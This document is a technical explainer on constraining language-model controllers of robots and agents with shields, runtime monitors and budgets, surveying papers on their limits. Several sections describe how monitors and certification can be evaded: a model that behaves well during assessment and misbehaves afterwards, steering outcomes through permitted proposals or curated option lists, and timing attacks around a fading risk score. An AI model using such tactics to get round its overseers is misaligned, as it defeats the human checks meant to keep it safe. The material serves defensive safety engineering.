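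Software can differ from the equations in the proof. For example, if a monitor treats a speed of 20 m/s as 20 km/h, which is 5.6 m/s, it requires only 2.6 m of clearance. Tests just inside and just outside the edge of the safe set catch such errors. If a tool generates the monitor's code, Zheng and colleagues recommend checking each generated version against its source, which avoids having to prove the tool correct.

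Finally, the enforcing part must not depend on the language model. For example, the model must not be able to edit a settings file that the shield reads or use up processor time that the monitor needs. The engineer should trace everything the enforcing part reads back to its source. The engineer can also run a replay test, giving the shield the same recorded sensor readings and executed commands twice, once with the model's real output and once with random text. If the permitted sets differ between the two runs, the model's output is influencing its own limits.

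### A speed limit that depends on a label

Suppose a robot has a rule that limits its speed on slippery ground, like the rule in SafeTap. It detects obstacles 2 m ahead and can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry floor but 0.5 m/s² on a wet one. It can therefore stop in time from speeds up to 4 m/s on the dry floor and 1.4 m/s on the wet one, and its shield enforces those two limits.

If the camera software labels a wet floor as dry, the shield permits 4 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 16 m to stop, and it hits an obstacle at 3.7 m/s. The proof is still valid, and the shield's log shows no violation because it contains the same wrong label. Zheng and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which a correctly formatted label passes through the interface but invalidates the reasoning that follows.

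If the language model sets the label as well as the speed, the rule no longer restricts it, because it can always choose the label that allows the highest speed, which here is 4 m/s, on every floor. Tests can estimate how often a camera mislabels a floor, but a language model's mistakes may come exactly when they matter. For example, if the software rejects a speed, gives "slippery floor" as the reason and prompts the model again, the model may answer with a different label. An attacker who can influence the model's input can try to cause the same change of label.

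A brief brake test can reveal the error, because a robot on a dry floor should slow at 4 m/s². A safer shield would treat every floor as slippery until a sensor or brake test outside the language model's control shows otherwise. Zheng and colleagues also want components to output "unknown" when they are uncertain, and the shield should treat that as slippery too. The language model can still make the robot more cautious. If it reads a wet-floor sign and outputs "slippery", the shield can apply the lower limit, and a false alarm only delays the robot.

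### Learning the plant model from data

Engineers who lack reliable equations for a robot can build a cautious model from recordings of its movements. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) does this for two small wheeled robots. GPT-4o received a text description of the robot's situation and goal, and output speeds and turn rates for the next three to five steps.

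A safety layer checked each plan by calculating reachable sets, which contain every state the robot could be in after each step:

1. It fits a linear model to 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space, centred on the planned command.
2. It applies this model to every state in the current set.
3. It enlarges the result to allow for random disturbances, for the linear model's errors on the recorded data, and for situations that lie between the recorded ones.
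4. It repeats this for the rest of the plan. If any set touches an obstacle, it adjusts the commands to move the set away and checks again.
5. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

The allowance for unrecorded situations is Lδ/2 in each direction, where δ is the largest distance from any possible situation to the nearest recorded one and L is the limit on how sharply the robot's response can change between situations. With L = 1.5 and δ = 0.04, each step adds 0.03 in each direction.

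Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe, whatever plans GPT-4o produces. As in Black-Box Simplex, the robot always has a stored plan for stopping safely. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot detects all of them instantly, that disturbances are bounded, that the robot can always brake to a stop, and that the recorded data give correct limits for L and δ.

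A simulated TurtleBot3 robot had no collisions in any tested case. A check took from 0.04 s (three obstacles and a three-step plan) to 0.22 s (five obstacles and a ten-step plan). The robot could pass within 0.1 m of obstacles, while a simpler filter that looked one step ahead needed 0.5 m of clearance and still allowed some collisions. A physical model car, the JetRacer, also drove around boxes to its target.

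An auditor would still question the sensing and the data. The simulated robot's laser beams were 5° apart, so a chair leg 3 cm wide could go undetected between two beams until the robot was about 34 cm away. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the JetRacer in the laboratory, and it would not have them elsewhere. The 600 recorded steps, if spread evenly over heading, speed and turn rate, would cover only about eight values of each. However, the method's main assumption is easy to monitor, because a single measured state outside its predicted set shows that the model is wrong.

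### Why a good record is weaker than a proof

Some assurance relies on trials alone. An evaluator watches the system until harmful events seem rare enough, certifies it, and then stops watching. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm this can allow if an adversary can interfere with the system, knows when it is certified, and still has access afterwards.

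An adversary that does nothing during the assessment leaves the evaluator with exactly the data that a clean system would produce, so no test can detect it. Suppose the evaluator certifies clean systems with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection. If harmful events occur at a rate of p in a clean system and v under attack, the adversary can cause an expected number of additional events of at least

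H(v − p)(1 − γ).

With 1,000 tasks, rates of 1% and 50%, and a 95% chance of certifying a clean system, the bound is about 466 additional harmful events. It is the same for every statistical test. Stricter tests support stronger claims about the assessment period, but they require many trials. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a rate one percentage point above a 45% reference rate takes about 22,900 trials. An adversary that waits for the certificate can still cause just as much harm afterwards. This doesn't violate the test's error guarantee, which covers only systems that are already harmful during the assessment.

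Singh then tested this in simulations. In a task for cooperating robots, an adversary waited for certification and then caused commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of the next 36 episodes. In a simulated bank, Singh continued each of 48 certified runs twice, once with an attack and once without. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. If the one uncompleted task is counted as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 additional violations per four tasks.

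In another experiment, a language model acting as the adversary had only unreliable hints about whether the assessment had ended. Its average estimate of the probability that it had ended was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. The hints also appeared to increase the number of violations, but that result is less certain because the increase is no longer statistically significant if uncompleted tasks are counted in the least favourable way.

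Continued monitoring limits the harm, because it can stop the system after certification. Singh's monitor reviews the evidence after every task and shuts the system down permanently when harmful events become too frequent. Let p₀ be the reference rate and α the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For eight or more tasks, the number of harmful events above the reference rate is then at most

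√(½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/4p₀)) + 1,

whatever the adversary does. With p₀ at 22.5% and α at 5%, that is about 22 events in 100 tasks and 257 in 10,000. The excess therefore falls from 22% of tasks to 2.6% as the run gets longer.

In live tests, this monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary knew its rule and saw its current reading. It raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But the system completed only 12.2 tasks on average before the monitor stopped it. At the original rate, those tasks would have produced 6.1 violations, so most of the reduction came from doing less work. This kind of monitoring also helps little when a single event is a fatal crash.

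A proof over all outputs does not have this weakness, because it does not use the language model's past behaviour as evidence. Trials are still the right way to check physical assumptions, since worn brake pads work no better during an inspection than at other times. But software inside a component can perform better when it is being tested, and Singh compares the waiting adversary to devices in cars that kept emissions low only during official tests.

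### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two papers prove that some guardrails people might want cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule forbids programs from ever performing a certain operation, such as opening a safe. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can answer in every case. Running a program for long enough will expose any violation, but it cannot confirm the safety of every safe program.

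Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a harmless program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a proof that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that approves only harmless programs can never approve this one, because approval would lead it to open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe, even though the rulebook doesn't approve it.

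*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for language models that run tools. No guardrail can be both sound (blocking every dangerous program) and complete (blocking nothing else), where a program counts as dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous one. Allowing only approved tools does not solve the problem if one of them is a general interpreter, because the model can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

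These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove particular systems safe. The theorems also hold only when running time or memory is unlimited. If programs are limited to T steps, a gatekeeper can check each one by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can compute the gatekeeper's decision about it and then do the opposite.

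Franco and Gershenson likewise find that safety is decidable for finite agents, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast in every case. Testers who can only observe the agent's choices may have to try every context it could be in. If the context has ten entries with 16 possible values each, there are about 1.1 trillion contexts.

A bounded controller avoids most of these difficulties by restricting the language model's output, for example to a target speed or a choice from a short menu of manoeuvres. The enforcing part can also check a command by its effect on the plant. For example, a safety filter can compare an acceleration with a limit, whatever program produced it. Such a filter also blocks some harmless actions, such as driving quickly towards an obstacle that is about to move away. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still work if there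 is a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

The theorems become relevant again if the model can write code that runs on the controller's computer. Accidental failures may be easy to catch. Among 2.2 million random programs in Pérez-Acle's simulations, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every one whose status was known. But this result may not hold for programs written by an attacker or a language model, because those programs are not random.

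Franco and Gershenson add that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. For instance, two robots that each draw up to 30 amperes are safe alone on a 50-ampere circuit, but together they can overload it. An audit therefore has to cover every machine that shares a resource or a space.

### ADMITBench's gates

A fault in a chemical plant can need a response that no simple limit captures. A language model may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that it has no authority to take. *ADMITBench*, which researchers at the company Refiant and Imperial College London released in August 2026, evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Each proposal has to pass five gates:

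| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant's description |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
| T2 | The proposal addresses the relevant hazard or passes the decision to someone else |
| T3 | The system has the authority to act, and the action follows procedure |
| T4 | A simulation or set of rules shows acceptable consequences over a fixed period |

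Two further tiers, T5 and T6, rank the proposals that pass and keep the records needed to reconstruct each verdict. A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, whereas a weighted average using the framework's weights would give 0.80 to a proposal that was perfect except for a zero on T3.

The framework has three levels of authority. At A0, the model can only advise. At A1, it can propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at A2, it can propose actions within a predefined range. In one distillation-column case, the model lacks the authority to intervene, so it must escalate the problem. Whether evidence counts as trustworthy depends on its source, regardless of what the model writes about it. The same rule needs to apply to the robot's terrain label.

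ADMITBench has not yet published results for any language model and lists model evaluations as future work. Its first release contains two example plants, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. The same team wrote both, so they are weak evidence that the format suits other plants. The T4 verdict also depends on the plant model in the test, which needs the same audit as the plant model in a controller's proof.

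### Aviation guidance

Aviation has a standard for placing safeguards around software that developers cannot fully verify. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. It also covers commercial off-the-shelf functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

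ASTM sets requirements for determining the safe boundaries, for how much the assurance system covers, and for its individual components. Those components must meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. The more harm a component's failure could do, the higher the level and the more rigorously developers have to build and test it. For the robot with the terrain label, the language model could remain unassured, but the shield would have to meet the required level. So would whatever supplies the label, because the shield doesn't work if the label is wrong.

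Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning behind the standard's revision. At that stage, the standard's title still referred only to the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, not to aircraft systems in general as the 2021 title does.

Slagel and colleagues report that NASA has published its own guidelines. They write that their machine-checked proof of a Simplex system does not cover the many difficulties of industrial deployment. The proof assumes that the monitor samples often enough and that the fallback works, and a development process like ASTM's is meant to provide evidence for both.

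### Evidence a reviewer should demand

1. A list of every assumption in the proof, with a number, a unit and a person responsible for each.
2. The proof files, and tests showing that the running code uses the same conditions.
3. Measurements of the strongest response that the fallback needs from the actuators, taken with a full load, worn parts and the worst permitted surface.
4. The largest difference between predicted and measured states, including in tests near the edge of the safe set.
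5. Error limits for every sensor that the enforcing part uses, and a test of what happens when a reading is missing, old or "unknown".
6. The longest possible delay between a measurement and its effect on the plant, with an explanation of why it cannot be longer.
7. A diagram of everything the enforcing part reads, with no route from the language model except its proposals, and the results of the replay test.
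8. Test runs in which a hostile program replaces the language model, knows the limits and looks for the worst permitted outputs.
9. A record of each assumption being broken on purpose, how long the system took to notice, and what it did.
10. The name of whoever monitors the system after approval, what they measure, and how they can stop it.
11. A list of changes that require a new audit, such as different tyres, sensors or limits.
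12. A list of outcomes that would be unacceptable even with every assumption intact, because the proof rules out only what the specification forbids.

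## Finding the harm that fits inside the limit

Even if every mechanism works and every assumption of the proof holds, a language model can still cause harm that the specification does not forbid. Harmful steering means using only permitted proposals to bring about an outcome the designers would reject. The cause may be a mistake, an attacker who manipulates the model's input, or a model pursuing its own aims. The analysis is the same in each case because it depends only on what the permitted set allows.

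### Five routes to a bad outcome

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines and laundry. A language model chooses its route, and a verified shield prevents collisions.

The specification may omit a harm. For example, the shield would let the robot carry laundry from an isolation ward through a ward of patients with weak immune systems, because no collision occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that its shields disable an action only when allowing it could lead to a violation of the specification. This design prevents unnecessary interference, but it also means that a shield allows any harm the specification doesn't cover.

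A model can also prevent progress. A robot that waits in a corridor all day never hits anyone.

Small permitted changes can add up. One detour delays a delivery by a few minutes, but a detour at every junction could make a medicine arrive too late to help. Sortify's penalty weights had the same weakness, since seven permitted doublings could move a weight across its whole range.

A model can also do harm by triggering the fallback repeatedly. Suppose the robot stops for 30 seconds whenever a proposal would bring it too close to someone. If the model makes such a proposal after every 10 seconds of driving, a 10-minute trip takes 40 minutes, even though each stop is a correct response to the proposal.

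The same bad advice can also reach many controllers. If one model sends 30 robots to the same lift, they don't collide, but nurses can't get a bed through.

### Computing the worst permitted outcome

To find such outcomes before deployment, the designer treats the model as an adversary that can make any permitted proposal and do nothing else. Let H be a measure of harm, such as the minutes a delivery takes. The designer computes

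W = max H(run)

over every sequence of permitted proposals and every response that the plant model allows. No model can do worse than W, whatever its intentions.

H has to measure harm that the specification doesn't already rule out. If H counted collisions, the proof would guarantee a W of zero and we would learn nothing from the test. For the hospital robot, better measures include delivery time, minutes spent blocking a doorway, and the number of trips between wards that should stay apart. Nurses and cleaners should help write the list of measures, because they know what goes wrong on a ward.

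Security researchers use a similar test. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) looks for the greatest damage an attacker can do while staying undetected. The paper notes that this problem is generally not convex, so a solver may be unable to confirm that it has found the true maximum. A search for bad sequences therefore gives only a lower bound on W. To get an upper bound, the designer has to calculate a set that contains every state the permitted proposals can reach.

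For a plant with one input, the calculation from a stability margin already gives a bounded set that contains every reachable state, provided that deviations shrink by themselves. If they grow, no such set exists.

*Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) does this calculation for linear plants with several inputs. The method finds an ellipsoid that contains every reachable state, then shrinks the limits on the inputs until the ellipsoid no longer crosses into the dangerous states. In the paper's example, three vehicles drive at 60 km/h, 1 m apart. Each has its own cruise control, and a shared network can add up to about 1 m/s² of acceleration in either direction.

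The ellipsoid for those limits included states where vehicles crash, and the middle and rear vehicles collided in a simulation where an attacker took over the network commands. With limits of about 0.22 m/s² for the middle vehicle and 0.17 m/s² for the other two, no sequence of commands can cause a crash in the model, but the vehicles take longer to reach the right speed and spacing. These limits may be tighter than necessary, because the ellipsoid is larger than the set of states the vehicles can reach.

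If the system also has an alarm, the test should let the adversary set it off sometimes. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses attacks that stay just below the alarm threshold as a benchmark for worst-case damage. It adds that attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations while raising alarms only as often as normal operation does, unless the system has further checks.

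### A 20-minute budget for the hospital robot

Suppose the robot passes five junctions on its way from the pharmacy to a ward. At each junction, it can take a 2-minute corridor or an 8-minute detour. The default route uses every corridor and takes 10 minutes. The collision shield permits both choices at every junction, so the slowest permitted route takes 5 × 8 = 40 minutes.

A designer could find this by listing all 32 routes. With 40 junctions there would be about 1.1 trillion, but working backwards from the ward still takes only 40 steps. If W_k is the worst time with k junctions left, then

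W_k = max(2, 8) + W_{k−1}.

Now suppose the ward needs the medicine within 20 minutes. The software can track the time across junctions and permit a choice only if

time used + time for this choice + 2 × (junctions left afterwards) ≤ 20.

If the model proposes the detour every time, this happens:

| Junction | Time used | Shortest total with a detour here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 min | Detour |
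| 2 | 8 min | 8 + 8 + 6 = 22 min | Corridor |
| 3 | 10 min | 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 min | Corridor |
| 4 | 12 min | 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 min | Corridor |
| 5 | 14 min | 14 + 8 + 0 = 22 min | Corridor |

The robot arrives after 16 minutes. The model can take only one detour, at any junction. The rule has to reserve time for the rest of the trip. Otherwise, the software would permit detours at the first two junctions, because together they take only 16 minutes, and the last three corridors would bring the total to 22.

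*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same logic to more complicated plants. It makes the remaining budget part of the state, calculates in advance when that budget is enough to finish safely, and removes any action that would leave too little. *Saute RL* (2022) had already added the remaining safety budget to the state, and *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) had counted how many more units of damage a run can take before it fails.

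A budget that holds only on average still allows a few very late deliveries. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore converts the remaining budget into a limit for each step. The simplest version would divide the remaining time equally among the remaining junctions. The robot would then have 4 minutes for the first junction, which is too little for a detour, and could take a detour only at the last junction. Equal shares suit a harm that is worse when it comes all at once, but this robot would get stuck if a bed blocked the first corridor.

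A drawback of the budget is that the robot cannot meet the deadline if beds block two corridors, because the quickest possible trip then takes 22 minutes. The software should then call a porter, and a sensor rather than the language model should report the blockage. Uncertain travel times leave even less room for detours. If a corridor can take up to 3 minutes, the rule has to reserve 3 minutes for each, and one detour barely fits. If a corridor can take up to 4 minutes, no detour fits.

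A series of decisions can cause harm even when each one is reasonable. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, give the example of a company that wants a customer service team balanced between speakers of two languages. The difference can be at most 10% of the team's size, so a team of 20 can have no more than 11 speakers of either language. Their shield counts past decisions and overrules a new one if it would make the limit impossible to meet. Over a fixed number of decisions, the shield guarantees that the limit is met in every run, even if its forecast of future applicants is wrong. A bad forecast only makes it overrule more decisions than necessary.

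Tighter limits cause more decisions to be overruled. The guarantee is also weaker when the limit has to hold at regular intervals, because it then depends on enough people from each group appearing in every period. Any budget limits only what it counts, so the robot's 20-minute budget would not stop it from carrying an infection between wards.

### Harm built from acceptable steps

The robot's budget resets with each delivery. If the model uses its detour every time, 30 deliveries take 8 hours instead of 5, even though none is late. A second budget of 60 extra minutes a day would allow only ten detours.

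Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study this problem in software agents that run unattended, repeatedly finding work, planning, calling tools and saving notes. Most safeguards monitor one task at a time and keep no record of it afterward, but an attacker's progress can remain in the agent's notes and task lists. As with repeated proposals to an imperfect monitor, the chance of at least one miss grows with each round. If misses are independent, a 5% miss rate gives a 51% chance over 14 rounds.

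Wu and colleagues doubt that misses are independent from round to round, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. In their test of ordinary safeguards, 2.9% of attacks succeeded in loops of five rounds and 6.2% in loops of ten, with no further rise at twenty. Harm accumulated, but far more slowly than it would if misses were independent.

They also prove, without assuming independence, that a monitor whose inputs look the same in an attack as in honest work raises the alarm equally often in both, as in the black ice example. To tell them apart, the monitor needs other evidence, such as a record that someone rejected the same task last week.

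Tracking past risk helps only if the risk score stays high for long enough. Suppose a suspicious event sets the score to 0.8, the score falls by 30% each round, and the software blocks sensitive tasks while the score is at least 0.5. After one quiet round the score is 0.56, and the software still blocks the task. After two it is about 0.39, and the software allows it. In a test with these numbers, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after one quiet round and 97% after two. When the score did not fade, no attacks succeeded after one, two or four quiet rounds.

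Their defence, LoopHarness, keeps such a score along with other records that survive from round to round. It also counts irreversible actions that break a written rule or come with evidence of an attack, and stops the loop when the count reaches a budget B. If at most m irreversible actions can happen between checks, the number of unauthorised actions that break a rule can never exceed B + m − 1. Other actions satisfy every rule but are still not what the operator wanted. A separate language model looks for those. If it catches them with a probability of at least δ in each round where they occur, the expected total of both kinds is at most

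B + m − 1 + m/δ.

With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the total is 8 actions, however many times the loop runs. The limit of 4 on rule-breaking actions holds even if the checking model is compromised. The other 4 is only an average, and it depends on a value of δ that nobody has established for every possible attack.

In the main test, 0.1% of 1,000 attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the alternatives. It completed 96.9% of the honest tasks, almost as many as an agent with no defence. However, the test favours LoopHarness because each of the five attack types broke a rule that one of its components checks. Removing that component raised the success rate to at least 96%. The test shows that the checks work and that each one is needed, but it provides little evidence about attacks nobody planned for. Wu and colleagues also ran the test with only one random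 seed and one set of models.

### Steering through the choice of options

A model can also steer an outcome without taking any action. Suppose it gives a nurse a list of three routes that omits the quickest one. Every route on the list passes the shield, and the nurse makes the decision.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the bank Grupo Santander, call this influence "selection power" in *Towards Selection as Power* (2026). It covers which options exist, which ones people see, and how the model describes them. They use "cosmetic alignment" for a system in which every option passes every check while the outcomes drift away from what the institution wanted. Their design gives the language model only one of four jobs:

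1. A fixed program generates the options, deliberately producing more than necessary.
2. The model scores each option and writes arguments for and against it.
3. Another fixed program removes options that break a rule, score below 0.3 on any measure or do worse overall than another option. It then picks from different categories, partly by lottery.
4. A final check blocks the list if an option lacks a counterargument or a required disclosure, and shuffles the order.

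The system seals the random numbers for the lottery before the model scores anything, so the model can't adapt its scores to them. Repeated faults stop the output until a person has reviewed it.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this on 15 financial tasks with five kinds of attack. An attack counted as successful if it biased the final list without being blocked. With every safeguard active, 45.3% of attacks succeeded. Averaged over twelve versions of the system, inflating the scores of a favoured option worked 83% of the time, placing scores just above the cut-off 75%, and one-sided arguments 30%. Attempts to manipulate the order never worked. Two of the twelve versions blocked everything, so inflated scores apparently worked almost every time in the other ten, including the full design.

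They conclude that the design prevents a model from forcing an outcome but not from making one much more likely. The results support only the second claim. In the full design, the most favoured option appeared on the list in more than 81% of runs on average. This concentration was about as high without any attack, so it may come largely from the small pool of options. The published results also don't include a system without safeguards, so they cannot show how much influence the design removes.

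The researchers did not test attacks that exclude an option, because the model cannot delete one. But the model could score an unwanted option below 0.3, and the fixed program would then remove it unless the lottery's reserved place brought it back. For the nurse's list, a simpler protection is to have the route software always include the quickest route. Stricter rules are not a general solution, because raising one cut-off to 0.95, or requiring one more disclosure, blocked every run.

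### Remedies for the other routes

Adding rules to the specification can address a harm it omits, but only if someone has thought of that harm. The hospital could forbid trips from the isolation ward to certain other wards. The shield would then have to track where the robot has been and what it is carrying, and the new rule might close the only short route. Some harms are a matter of degree. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield for traffic lights that weighs waiting times against a penalty for overruling the main controller. Someone has to set those weights, and a badly chosen one could leave drivers on a side road waiting far too long.

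A liveness requirement addresses blocked progress, but it is harder to enforce than a safety property. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe software that uses a map of which states can follow which to compute the moves a system must eventually make to reach its goal. At run time, the software uses the history so far to make those moves more likely, and an adjustable setting controls how strongly it does so. For example, a robot could pursue its own task most of the time but head for the charger when its battery runs low.

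A higher setting brings faster progress but interferes more with the task. The method needs an accurate map and access to the controller's action probabilities, which it adjusts. It guarantees only that the robot will eventually arrive, with no deadline. "Arrives within 20 minutes" is a safety property, because a late robot violates it at a definite moment, so a time budget works better for the medicine.

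To stop a model from triggering the fallback repeatedly, the designer can limit how often the model gets control back. As with a dwell time, the limit must never apply to the fallback itself. For example, after three emergency stops in one trip, the robot could follow the default route without the model. Three stops of 30 seconds add 1.5 minutes, so even a trip with a detour takes at most 17.5 minutes. However, in a busy corridor, the robot could reach the limit and stop using the model even if the model didn't cause the stops.

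An attacker can also try to cause a shutdown. When Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted only to trigger LoopHarness's lasting risk score, the agent never completed all its tasks in an episode, though it did in every episode without the defence. They recommend that an authorised person clear the block for a specific task, but they have not tested this, and it works only if somebody is on duty. A hospital whose robots can fall back on a good default route loses much less than one whose robots stop.

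Advice that reaches many controllers is dangerous because the errors no longer cancel out. Suppose one language model advises 10,000 home batteries, and each may charge up to 1 kW faster or slower than planned. Independent errors of about 0.5 kW would typically change the total by 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 kW. If the language model tells every battery to charge at the maximum rate, the total rises by 10 MW, which is 200 times as much. Du and Chan model networks in which each controller has its own bounded disturbance and also affects its neighbours. A designer who uses their model has to assume that every disturbance can reach its bound at the same moment and in the same direction.

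Staggering the advice gives people time to react. If it reaches a tenth of the batteries every 10 minutes, the first group adds only 1 MW, and an operator can stop the rest. But good advice also takes 90 minutes to reach every battery, and staggering doesn't help if nobody is watching. Using several different models helps if they fail in different ways, but models that are given the same false weather forecast may all make the same mistake.

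A limit on the batteries' total power is stronger. If the local grid has 4 MW to spare, restricting each battery to 0.4 kW guarantees that together they stay within that amount, but it also prevents any battery from using its full 1 kW when the others are idle. A central program could share the 4 MW more efficiently, but it would add a component that can fail.

### When is a limit enough?

The case for relying on limits is strongest for narrow plants with well-understood harms. Suppose a language model can set a building's temperature only between 18 and 22°C. The possible harms are discomfort, stale air from an overworked ventilation system, and a higher fuel bill. The owner can calculate the worst of each and decide whether to accept it. If every permitted outcome is acceptable, nobody has to know the model's goals or whether an attacker controls it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that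 engineers routinely write specifications for narrow applications, including collision avoidance, drones and medical device software. They also recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A temperature range is such a specification, unlike an instruction to sell as much as possible.

One objection is that most of the work people want from language models is not narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a designer would need a very detailed model of the world to forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, and people would still disagree about what counts as harm. The worst-outcome test does not solve this problem because it covers only the harms on its list, and the people who write the list can overlook the same things as the people who wrote the specification. Wu and colleagues prove that an unauthorised action that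 passes all their fixed rules must lie within the operator's declared policy. This leaves a gap between that policy and what the operator meant, and a capable adversary would look for harm there. Narrowing the policy shrinks the gap but also removes some of the freedom that made the model useful.

Engineers can list the ways a hospital robot could hit a person and calculate the longest delay the limit permits. For a system that ranks news for millions of readers, they can limit how far each ranking moves, but they have no reliable model of what people will believe after a year of permitted rankings, so they cannot compute the worst permitted outcome.
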